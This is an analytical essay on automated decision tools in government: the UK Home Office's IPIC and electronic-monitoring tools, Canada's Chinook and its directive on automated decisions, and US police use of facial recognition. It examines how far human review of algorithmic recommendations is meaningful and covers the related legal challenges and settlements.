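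Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) picks out migrants for immigration decisions and enforcement. The first detailed account came from Privacy International, a campaign group that works on surveillance and data. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions, and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens kept their right to live in the UK after Brexit. The group's later article, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, also lists detention, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments.

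The recommendations come from "business rules", conditions that the department sets in advance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles freedom of information disputes as well as data protection, recorded in a November 2024 notice that the Home Office develops these rules internally. The rules are closer to the points system that ICE used for detention than to Durham's random forest, although Privacy International calls IPIC an AI tool. Because the rules are fixed, the Home Office should be able to explain why any particular person is on a list.

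The department has refused to say exactly which actions IPIC recommends, arguing that migrants would "game" the system by submitting false information. Privacy International, which got the manuals after a year of requests and a complaint to the ICO, replied that a list of possible recommendations reveals nothing about how the software arrives at them. People who have to report to the authorities already know that officers can detain them when they turn up. This weakens a better argument for secrecy, that migrants might stop reporting if they knew IPIC was selecting people for detention from those due to report that week.

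The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023) is a user guide for one group of staff, in Reporting and Offender Management, who deal with migrants required to report regularly to a Home Office centre. The officer works through these steps:

1. The officer selects a region and an "action". Each action stands for a set of business rules describing the people who might be suitable for it.
2. The officer sets a range of reporting dates and can narrow the search by reporting centre or nationality.
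3. IPIC lists the people who match, with their reporting dates, nationality and gender. The officer opens the names one by one, starting at the top.
4. The officer reads the person's data in IPIC and in the department's main case system, and then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or places it on hold.

An official who opens a person's file in the ordinary way has to ask what should happen to that person. An officer using IPIC starts with a possible action and receives a list of people it could be applied to, then has to decide whether IPIC "appropriately recommended the case" for that action. Someone who plainly meets the rules was, in one sense, appropriately recommended, even if a milder step would be enough or no action would be best.

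The officer also reviews only the people on the list. Being left off a list for detention does people no harm. But if any of the actions IPIC recommends help people, such as easing their bail conditions, someone the rules miss may never have their case reviewed for that action, and an official will have no recommendation to override.

As a serious safeguard, the guide requires officers to check the person's record in the main case system, especially the notes, "and not just IPIC" before they decide. An officer who does this has looked at information beyond IPIC's output, as the European authorities recommended in their 2018 guidance on token review. How often officers do this presumably depends on how many names they have to clear before the next reporting day.

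### Accept, reject or hold

Under the same guide, the three choices require different amounts of explanation.

| Choice | Reason required | Written explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | None | Book the action in the case system |
| Reject | Tick at least one from a list | Required only if no listed reason fits, otherwise "desirable" | Confirm that the case system is up to date |
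| Place on hold | Tick one from a list | Required only if no listed reason fits, otherwise "desirable" | Confirm that the case system is up to date |

Privacy International says caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and calls this a "design nudge" towards acceptance. That is a little too strong for reporting staff, who can usually reject a recommendation by ticking a box. The group also had manuals for other teams, whose rules may be stricter. Ticking the box takes little extra effort, and an officer who accepts still has to book the action, so it is not obvious which choice a tired officer would prefer on effort alone.

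The missing reasons for acceptance are more troubling than the extra tick. A manager can see why an officer rejected a recommendation and question it, but when an officer accepts one, IPIC records only the click. The main case system may hold a fuller note, but nobody can tell from the IPIC record whether the officer spent twenty minutes or two seconds on the case. If the Home Office had to show that its reviews were meaningful, it would need evidence about the accepted cases, for which IPIC requires none.

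Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International. This may be because an accepted recommendation can already have led to a letter or an appointment, which staff would have to withdraw or cancel. But a wrong acceptance is the mistake that harms the migrant, and staff have less time to correct it in IPIC. The shorter window matters less if they can still cancel the action itself in the main case system.

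The department could probably work out how often officers agree with IPIC, because the software counts accepted, rejected and held cases for each region, and the guide includes a lesson on management reports. But an acceptance rate would be ambiguous, as VioGén's 95 per cent was. A better test would be to add a few people who do not meet the rules to the lists and count how many of them officers accept. Managers would have to stop those cases before they affected the people concerned.

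### The records behind a recommendation

The quality of the officer's review depends on the information available. Privacy International says that IPIC can process a person's health and vulnerabilities, past detention, criminal convictions and ethnic origin, as well as "associations data", which link the person to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. Chicago's police list also scored people partly by those around them. A migrant may not know that such a link is on file, and so may have no chance to explain it.

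According to Privacy International, the Home Office has listed thousands of migrants with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. An officer who checks the main case system will catch a mistake that exists only in IPIC. But if IPIC took the wrong status from that system, the two records will agree, and the officer will become more confident in the error.

The complaint also treats IPIC's nationality filter as possible direct discrimination. The guide confirms that officers can choose to filter by nationality and can select several countries at once. This is useful to a department that arranges removals country by country, but it also lets an officer work through every recommended person from one country while people with similar histories from elsewhere wait. In that case the officer has chosen the nationality and the software has only supplied the names. The Home Office would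 need legal authority for the unequal treatment, as it did for the visa tools.

### The harm score and the ankle tag

Some people on immigration bail have to wear a GPS ankle tag that tracks them day and night. The Home Office reviews each case every three months with the help of the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). According to Privacy International, the tool generates a harm score, which sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag before moving to a "non-fitted device", a tracker not attached to the body. It can also recommend whether the person should switch or stay on the tag.

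The Home Office's *Equality impact assessment* of these devices is consistent with this account but vaguer. In it, the Home Office expects the time before transfer to be longer "on average" for people who pose a high risk of harm and comply less well with their bail conditions. Fixed minimum periods for each score would produce that pattern, but so would officials weighing each case themselves.

Suppose the minimum is three months for a low score and twelve for a high one (these periods are invented). A man with a high score has reviews after three, six and nine months. If the minimum binds the reviewing official, all three reviews must end the same way, whatever he has done in the meantime, and the software added nine months of tagging on the first day. If the official may reject the recommendation and move him early, the score is only a strong default.

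Privacy International leans towards the first reading. It says reviewers can accept or reject a recommendation but have no broader discretion, and it regards the harm score as an example of solely automated processing. The annexes to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include three review forms, whose titles cover people staying on monitoring, people suitable for the non-fitted device and people who already have one. None of the titles refers to ending GPS tracking altogether, although staff may have another form for that.

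In the equality assessment, however, the Home Office says it expects staff to immediately move people with relevant vulnerabilities, such as pregnant women or those with serious skin conditions around the ankle. At least some people can therefore skip the usual wait, provided someone at the department knows about the vulnerability. It is unclear whether any human decides the minimum wait for a healthy man with a high score, and he would have a good argument that nobody does.

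Article 22 covers simple calculations as well as complicated ones, and months of constant tracking are hard to dismiss as a trivial effect. The Home Office could reasonably defend fixed periods by arguing that they treat people with similar records alike and that a clerk with a printed table would reach the same result, but this would not address Article 22.

Another automatic step may come before the reviewer sees the case. Privacy International says an unpublished policy seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions. If so, someone whose battery ran out on a long bus journey would have a breach on file. The tool would count it as poor compliance, and the reviewer might reasonably keep the person tagged because of it, even though no official had considered whether the person did anything wrong.

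According to Privacy International, the Home Office did not write a separate data protection impact assessment for the EMRT. It relied on the one for IPIC because it considered the tools' functions similar, even though the power to tag people comes from a different Act and only the EMRT sets a minimum period. A separate assessment would have been the natural place to explain who decides that period.

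### A red or green light for a marriage

Couples in the UK must give notice before they marry. If one partner is a foreign national without a secure right to live there, the Home Office can extend the notice period from 28 days to 70 while it investigates whether the relationship is genuine. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, describes software that automatically gives a red or green light to flag possible sham marriages. A red light, or "fail", leads to an investigation.

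An official still decides whether the marriage is a sham, so the tool is advisory in the usual sense. But a red light can add six weeks to a couple's wait and lead to an inquiry into their private life, even if the investigators clear them. The label in CARS affects how closely an officer examines an application, whereas the red light may determine whether a couple is investigated at all, which makes the sorting hard to defend as ordinary administration.

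To find out whether the rules are unfair to some nationalities, the Home Office would have to investigate a random sample of couples rated green as well and compare the results.

### The complaint of August 2025

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and the EMRT, drawing on documents from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and two law firms, Duncan Lewis and Wilson Solicitors. Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International's 94-page submission accused the Home Office of using the tools in a way that limits human involvement in decisions.

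The summary in Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists eight legal claims, and only one of them alleges solely automated decisions. It is also the most cautious, since it says that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making such decisions. The other seven would stand even if an official thought hard about every recommendation:

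- The Home Office did not properly tell people what data the tools use or how.
- It had no clear legal basis for the processing.
- It used the data in ways people would not reasonably expect.
- It collected and used more data than it needed.
- It fed the tools with data it had gathered for other purposes.
- It kept some of the data for too long.
- It carried out an inadequate impact assessment for IPIC and none for the EMRT.

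JCWI's case against the visa streaming tool also focused on grounds that did not depend on the software making the final decision. This was sensible because the Home Office responds to the charge of automation by saying that an official reviews every recommendation. The instructions in the IPIC guide support that response, though they don't show what officials do in practice. The response is less convincing for the EMRT if the harm score sets a minimum period that the reviewer cannot shorten. It is mostly irrelevant to the other seven claims. For example, careful review by a caseworker does not make it lawful to keep data for too long, and Privacy International says the EMRT appears to have no time limit for keeping it.

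Privacy International wants an enforcement notice ordering the Home Office to stop all processing by the two tools, or at least to bring it into line with the law. The request is plausible because the ICO and two courts had already ruled against the department's GPS tagging policy. Computer Weekly reported in a headline that the ICO was investigating, but in May 2026, nine months after the complaint, Privacy International's page about it still listed no outcome.

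### Asylum summaries and age estimates

Chiusi's report, published by the Open Rights Group on 27 October 2026, covers more systems that the Home Office is testing or using. They include AI that summarises asylum interviews and country policy information, and AI that sifts the mobile phones of people who entered irregularly. The report draws on expert interviews and documents released under freedom of information law. Chiusi argues that the technology encodes discrimination and that officials cite national security to avoid disclosure. He also describes a "regulatory vacuum" that ministers do not intend to fill.

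That last charge is too strong, since data protection and equality law both apply to these tools, and Privacy International found eight grounds for complaint in data protection law alone. But Privacy International needed a year of requests to learn roughly what IPIC does, which is longer than a migrant facing removal has. Chiusi recommends a proper public register of government AI tools and strict regulation of high-risk uses before deployment, which would deal with that delay.

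A summary gives no score or recommendation, so it looks even more like an aid than IPIC does, but it can still influence the result. An asylum claim may depend on one detail in a long interview, such as the date of an arrest. An official who reads only the summary will not know if that detail is missing, and one who also reads the whole interview will notice but save little time. A summary of country policy is easier to check if it links to the passage it came from.

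Summaries also have no override rate, because an official has nothing to accept or reject. The Home Office could instead give the same claims to two groups of officials, one with the full interview and one with the summary, and compare how often they grant asylum. Any large difference would show that the summaries were affecting decisions.

In July 2025 the Home Office announced plans to use software that estimates a person's age from their face to assess whether asylum seekers are under 18. The software's output is closer to a score than a recommendation. The department expects to launch the scheme in 2027. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch joined 62 civil society groups in a letter calling on the department to halt it, objecting that the technology is experimental, may be inaccurate and discriminatory, and threatens children's privacy.

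Small errors in estimated age matter a great deal for people close to 18. If the software's estimates for people who are exactly 17 were spread evenly between 15 and 19 (an invented range), it would classify a quarter of those children as adults. The Home Office could protect them by treating people as adults only if their estimated age is over 19, but then more adults would be mistaken for children and placed in children's accommodation. Whoever sets that threshold decides which mistake is more common, as Durham's police did when they weighted HART towards false alarms.

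An official may still make the final decision on each person's age. Without software, that official would guess from appearance, which is also unreliable, so a well-tested estimate could be an improvement. But an official who thinks a boy looks 16 and then sees an estimate of 19 may find it hard to trust their own judgement.

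## 2018 to 2026: Canada's wider rule and the visa software said to fall outside it

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists federal officials as well as software that replaces them, whereas Europe restricts only "solely" automated decisions. A department therefore can't avoid the Directive by describing a tool as advisory. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which decides visa applications, has applied the Directive to its machine-learning systems but has treated Chinook, a spreadsheet program that helps officers process applications and write refusals, as outside it.

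### A rule for tools that "assist"

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. It is an instruction to departments rather than an Act of Parliament, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks it. The Directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

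The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of what the Directive covers, including software that scores a client, recommends an option, sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, or summarises a client's information for an officer. The Directive does not cover clerical checks, such as whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or rules that need no judgement, such as a minimum age set by regulation. National security systems are exempt. So is software that a department built or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified it since.

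A department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places a system on one of four levels, before it launches the system. The table combines the current score bands with requirements from the 2023 version of the Directive.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effect on people | Who may make the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
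| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | The software alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | The software alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | A human | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A human | The Treasury Board |

Other duties increase with the level. From Level II, the department must tell clients about the automation and have at least one outside expert review the system. Level IV requires at least two experts. At the higher levels, the department must give an individual explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service, while a general explanation of common results is enough at the lowest level.

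The scoring gives departments some room to lower a system's impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* measures risk with 65 questions worth up to 169 points, and safeguards with another 41 worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points can take 15 per cent off its risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 for risk, or 53 per cent, would be at Level III. With 62 safeguard points, its score would fall to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II, where no human has to make the decision. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can also lower the level.

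The Treasury Board has tightened the Directive several times. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring. The amendments also strengthened the rules on testing for bias and required departments to publish the assessment and the expert review before launching a system. Changes in June 2025 added more detailed questions to the assessment and made senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

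### What Chinook does with an application

IRCC piloted Chinook in 2018 and launched it in 2019, according to IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee. Officers can choose to use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Without it, they read each application across several screens of the department's main case database, which is slow in offices with poor internet connections. Chinook copies the information into an Excel spreadsheet, with a row for each applicant and columns for facts such as age and marital status, so an officer can work through many applicants on one screen.

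The spreadsheet also includes flags, which officers in the field propose. Some are keywords that mark an application as urgent, such as one from someone travelling to a wedding. Others are risk indicators, which warn the officer about a trend that IRCC has detected. IRCC keeps the terms secret because publishing them could help fraudsters, and it doesn't track their use across its offices. It therefore probably cannot say how often officers refuse applicants with a risk indicator.

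IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a second committee briefing, explains that an officer who decides to refuse an application selects the grounds, and Chinook fills in template language that the officer can edit. If an officer selects the same ground for thirty applicants, all thirty refusals start from the same paragraph, and the officer has to do extra work to make any of them specific. In the UK, visa officers in Croydon had also relied on standard paragraphs, though mostly to explain why they had issued a visa.

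IRCC says Chinook made processing 18 to 30 per cent more efficient. The figure comes from a sample study of overseas offices in December 2020, but IRCC's briefings don't give the number of offices or applications, or explain how the study measured efficiency. If efficiency means applications processed per hour, an application that took 20 minutes would take 15 to 17. IRCC attributes the gain to less waiting for screens to load and to a "shorter review time per application". Less waiting doesn't harm applicants, but shorter reviews may mean that officers read less, and the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

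The department denies that Chinook makes reviews less thorough. In 2022 it told the committee that officers "continue to review all client-submitted information". IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), an updated briefing, omits the word "all" and the sentence about template refusals. This may only be editing, but the department had answered its critics by saying that officers reviewed all the information.

In January 2022, an MP asked the government why study permit refusals had increased significantly since IRCC introduced Chinook (openparliament.ca, 2022). IRCC says that refusal rates vary from year to year and that officers consider each case on its facts. A rise over the same period is weak evidence against the software, because the applicants may also have changed. Since Chinook is optional, IRCC could compare officers who use it with colleagues in the same office who don't.

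### The assessment that did not appear

IRCC argues that Chinook should be treated differently because it contains no AI or "built-in decision-making algorithms" and neither makes nor recommends decisions. This may be true, but the Directive isn't limited to systems that use AI or recommend decisions. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, lists the kinds of automated system the department uses. One kind creates notes that summarise basic information about each client, so that officers spend less time searching the case database. IRCC describes Chinook's function in much the same way.

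The department could argue that copying facts from a database into a spreadsheet is clerical work. That argument is persuasive for a column showing the applicant's age, but less persuasive for a risk indicator, which directs the officer to possible concerns, or for a template refusal, which supplies part of the reasoning.

Chinook's launch date gives IRCC a better argument, because the Directive exempts software from before April 2020 that the department has not significantly modified. IRCC planned to move Chinook from Excel to the cloud. Under the government's guide, moving unchanged software to the cloud does not end the exemption, but upgrading its functions does. IRCC's briefings do not give enough detail to tell which applies to the new Chinook.

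IRCC nevertheless promised an assessment of Chinook in response to two reports by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration, the earlier of which was *Differential Treatment in Recruitment and Acceptance Rates of Foreign Students* (2022). In October 2023 the department said it expected to finish the assessment that autumn. Its February 2024 briefing repeated that date, which had already passed. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a December 2023 reply to an MP's question, lists seven published assessments, and Chinook's is not among them.

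The 2026 note for the minister mentions Chinook only to correct press reports that it uses AI. In the same note, IRCC says that it assesses all automated systems that support officers' decisions, "whether these systems use AI or not". IRCC may have assessed Chinook internally, but there is no sign that it published an assessment.

Chinook is in effect a workaround, because officers have used it for years without the public assessment that new tools require. Nothing suggests that IRCC built it to avoid the Directive. IRCC was piloting the program before the Directive existed, and slow connections gave it a real reason to build one.

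### Software that may approve but not refuse

IRCC did publish an assessment of its triage of visitor visa applications. The system began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. In January 2022 IRCC updated the models for both countries, added a third for the rest of the world, and published the assessment. The timing fits the rule that an older system comes under the Directive when a department significantly modifies it.

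Machine learning finds patterns in officers' past decisions, and IRCC uses the patterns to write fixed "if-then" rules. The rules sort new applications and automatically approve straightforward ones on eligibility, the part of the assessment that covers whether the applicant meets the visa's conditions. The system cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. Applications it does not approve go to an officer, and IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

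IRCC's ban on automated refusals is a valuable safeguard, but the Directive did not require it. IRCC rated the triage at Level II, where software may make decisions alone, and the immigration statute also allows automated systems to make decisions. IRCC could therefore drop the ban without breaking the Directive, unless the change raised the system's level.

Automatic approvals can still affect the applicants the software doesn't approve. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 applicants deserve refusal, and the software correctly approves 400 of the others. Officers then see 600 applications and should refuse one in six instead of one in ten. An officer who gets used to the higher rate may start to expect reasons to refuse. The rules also reflect past decisions, so applicants from a group that officers often refused will probably get fewer automatic approvals, even if some of those refusals were wrong.

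Another assessed system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, looks for patterns in confirmed fraud cases. IRCC says that its analytics systems "operate independently of Chinook". But according to evidence in the court case *Mehrara*, patterns found by the tool could become risk indicators in Chinook after staff had checked them for bias. The Directive may therefore cover the system that finds a pattern, while IRCC treats Chinook, which shows the pattern to the officer, as only a display.

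### Ocran and Haghshenas

Refused applicants can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and the government chose one such case, *Ocran*, about a refused study permit, to test its position on Chinook. IRCC had not kept its Chinook spreadsheets, so they were missing from the official record that a department must give the court. The government filed a sworn statement to show that the record was complete without them, according to *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, published by CILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

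The court dismissed the application in February 2022 because it found the refusal reasonable. It did not rule on the spreadsheets, since the parties did not dispute them. IRCC told the parliamentary committee that the result supported its view of Chinook, but acknowledged that the applicant had not challenged the tool.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian applicant who wanted to open a business installing lifts, challenged the refusal in court after an officer in Ankara denied him a work permit. He argued that the decision rested on AI in the form of Chinook, and that it could not be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input. In March 2023, the Federal Court (2023) found that an officer had made the decision, though with "input assembled by artificial intelligence". Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case, holding that the test was whether the decision was reasonable,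 regardless of any use of AI.

The judge in *Haghshenas* accepted that Chinook was AI, which IRCC denies, but this did not affect the result. IRCC has since complained that judges wrongly link Chinook with AI, while citing the case in its favour.

The officer's notes did not help the applicant, because they discussed his projected profits, his lack of evidence of any clients and his failure to budget for a warehouse, details that no template would contain.

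### Mehrara and the deleted spreadsheets

Fatemah Mehrara, also from Iran, had a place on a master's course in management at a Canadian university. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and her study plan explained how the course would help her start again. An officer refused the permit, partly because the officer saw no "logical progression" in her studies and career. According to the case notes, the officer had used "Chinook 3+".

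Her lawyers argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's freedom to decide and that the court record was incomplete without the software's output. They also asked the court to stop presuming that officers in Chinook cases had considered all the evidence. Their main evidence was a 1,105-page statement, including exhibits, by William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the software. The government relied on statements by officials. When the lawyers cross-examined the officer, she said she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were.

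In October 2024 the Federal Court (2024) overturned the refusal because the officer had failed to answer the detailed explanation in the study plan, not because of Chinook. Justice Michael Battista called the argument about the officer's freedom speculative and kept the presumption. He considered the missing spreadsheets irrelevant because the mistake was visible in the written reasons and the file showed no risk indicator. He sent the application to a different officer and did not restrict the use of Chinook.

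The officers' notes in the two Iranian cases have the same two sentences at or near the end, though the plans they were considering were quite different. The first is "Weighing the factors in this application." with a full stop where a comma belongs. Both officers probably used the same template. Such standard wording reveals little about an officer's reasoning, but it does not show that either officer failed to think about the application.

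*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026), by the Canadian immigration lawyers Karas and Asadi, describes *Safarian* (2023), a court case about template language. The judge held that such language is not automatically improper, but that the court must be able to see that the officer considered the facts. He overturned the officer's refusal because the reasons were illogical.

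### Why an officer's signature was enough

Canadian courts usually ask whether the reasons for a decision make sense given the evidence and the law. An officer who signs a refusal adopts its reasons, including any that came from a template. The court also presumes that the officer read everything in the file unless the applicant proves otherwise. Visa applicants have no right to enter Canada, so the courts require only a low level of procedural fairness. Neither *Haghshenas* nor *Mehrara* mentions the Directive, so the judges did not consider whether IRCC should have assessed Chinook.

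This approach works well against bad reasons. Mehrara won without proving anything about the software. It works poorly if a risk indicator makes an officer suspicious but the officer writes a plausible refusal on other grounds. The applicant would have to show that the software influenced the result, but IRCC deletes Chinook's output every day. Any risk indicator should still appear in the main case notes, but the officer's working notes would be gone.

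Mehrara's lawyers had not used the court's procedure for obtaining documents, because there was nothing left to obtain. Battista wrote that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", especially where risk indicators are present. IRCC says the deletion protects privacy by keeping Chinook from becoming another database of personal information. IRCC could meet both concerns by saving the relevant row in the applicant's existing file.

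Later applicants have had no more success with general complaints about the software, according to Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper from a Canadian immigration law firm, argues that Chinook undermines individual assessment and that many applicants cannot afford to challenge a refusal in court. The overturned refusals support the complaint about poor reasons, but they don't show whether officers wrote better reasons before Chinook.

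### The 2026 strategy

In its first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in February 2026, IRCC says that its automated rules have assessed more than 7 million applications and repeats that no tool may refuse an application or recommend refusal.

The strategy divides uses of AI into three categories. The first, "everyday" use, covers low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". IRCC gives triaging applications as an example. This conflicts with the government's guide, which lists triage by machine-defined complexity among the uses the Directive covers. IRCC has published assessments for several triage systems, so classifying triage as "everyday" has not yet exempted them from the Directive. But staff who rely on the strategy when planning a new system could conclude that triage needs no assessment.

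## 2019 to 2026: facial recognition matches treated as leads, and searches done by others

US police departments that use facial recognition often have an internal rule similar to Europe's restriction on "solely" automated decisions. Software may suggest a suspect, but officers may not arrest that person on the suggestion alone. Some detectives have met the rule on paper by adding a second step that depends on the software's match, such as showing the suggested face to a witness. In cities that banned the technology, some officers asked another agency to run the search.

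### A list of faces that look alike

A face search starts with a "probe image", often a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with every photo in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence pictures, and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones. A person then looks through the candidates and may pick one. In a Michigan case described in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an examiner picked the wrong man from hundreds of candidates.

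The software ranks photos by likeness, so it can produce a list of candidates even when the offender isn't in the database, in which case every candidate is innocent. A bigger database also contains more lookalikes. If, hypothetically, one person in 50,000 resembled the offender closely enough to rank near the top, a database of 250,000 faces, about the size of the one in St Louis, would contain about five lookalikes.

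Facial recognition is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. Nobody has independently tested it as police often use it, with a blurred still and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches. In 2019, federal tests showed that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

Police call a facial recognition match an "investigative lead". The city of St Louis warns officers in its policy that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". This is sensible, since a match, like an anonymous tip, can point detectives to the right person without proving anything.

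But because prosecutors don't present a lead as evidence, in most places they don't have to tell defendants that software picked them out, according to MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter. At the start of 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Police in 15 states gave the newspaper records of more than 1,000 investigations that used the technology, and The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reports that many of the people arrested never knew it had been used. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about a search can't argue that the image was too poor to search with.

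### Arrests without other evidence

*Arrested by AI*, published in January 2025, identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Among the remaining 23, it found that 15, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the department's own policy.

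That is almost two-thirds of the departments, not of the arrests, and a department with a single such case counts as much as one with fifty. The 23 were also the ones that kept detailed records and handed them over, and departments that do neither may well be less careful.

Not all of these arrests were mistakes. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four of them, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor said officers should be free to use "common sense and available methods".

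The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests. By spring 2026, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler's tally for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed fourteen. It leaves out one of the newspaper's eight, Jason Vernau, presumably because the software identified him correctly. He was the man in the bank video that Miami police searched, but the bank had sent them the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque. Police held him for three days without checking the time of the transaction. Including him brings the total to fifteen, and there are probably others because police are secretive about their searches.

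### From a blurred still to a jail cell

Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four, went from a match to a criminal charge in four steps:

1. In December 2020 two men beat a security guard on a train platform outside St Louis. A small camera on a parked bus recorded them.
2. Months later, a detective ran a still from the video through the mugshot database. A hood and a surgical mask hid part of the attacker's face. The software returned several names, and the detective built a case against Gatlin, who was in the database because of earlier arrests.
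3. In August 2021 officers showed the guard, Michael Feldman, six photos. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure. A detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and he picked Gatlin.
4. Police arrested Gatlin five days later. In their complaint, they wrote only that he "has been identified", without explaining how.

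Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off his ankle monitor while on conditional release. His public defender noticed a mention of facial recognition in the police report and began to research it. In February 2024 the judge watched the body-camera video of the line-up and barred the identification from court. Prosecutors had no other evidence and dropped the charges in March.

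A detective chose the candidate, a witness signed the photo and prosecutors brought the charge, so the software was never formally the sole basis for a decision, even though every later step depended on its match.

### Why the line-up adds so little

Even a properly run line-up would have been weak confirmation of a face search match. Police usually suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint, so a witness who picks that person adds new evidence. After a face search, police already suspect someone because he looks like the offender, so a witness who picks him adds little.

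An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Police think there is a 20 per cent chance that their suspect is guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect from six photos 80 per cent of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the other five men, a witness who feels obliged to choose will pick him one time in six, so being picked raises the chance that he is guilty from 20 to about 55 per cent. But if software selected him because he resembled the offender, the witness may pick him 80 per cent of the time even when he is innocent, in which case being picked leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

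Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken witnesses, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way, whether or not they realise it. Philip Mayor, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, called the result "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. In other cases an officer compared the two photos without a witness, repeating the comparison the software had already made.

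### Detroit's rule against counting the match twice

Mayor represented Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 over stolen watches. Facial recognition software had wrongly flagged his driving licence photo (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Williams sued, alleging that a detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application (ACLU, *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

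In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, without admitting liability. The agreement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and its main terms are:

- Officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant solely on the basis of a face-search lead combined with a line-up identification. They need additional independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data.
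- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that there is reliable independent evidence against the suspect. The officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows from it.
- Officers must attach the lead report to any warrant request, and the paperwork must identify faults in the image, such as poor light.
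- Police may search only for suspects in violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, and only with still images.

The first term closes the gap that the Gatlin case exposed. Under an ordinary "sole basis" rule, a lead and a line-up seem to be two pieces of evidence, but Detroit counts them as one. Its rules would have stopped the case against Gatlin before the line-up, because police had no evidence besides the lead.

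The settlement doesn't specify how much independent evidence is enough. Its examples include "establishment of a timeline", which could mean little more than showing that the suspect was in town. But the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the rules before then. The police also had to audit arrests since 2017 that followed face searches and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent support. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the rules the best in the country, although the group considers any police use of the technology deeply problematic. Indiana has since put a similar protection into state law.

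### Asking the department next door

By 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had gone further than Detroit and voted to ban police use of facial recognition. A ban avoids the question of how much weight a match carries, but a city can bind only its own staff. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, the council member Ricky Burgess called it "window dressing", since the police were already using facial recognition through the state. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), a review of 17 bans, found police elsewhere taking a similar view.

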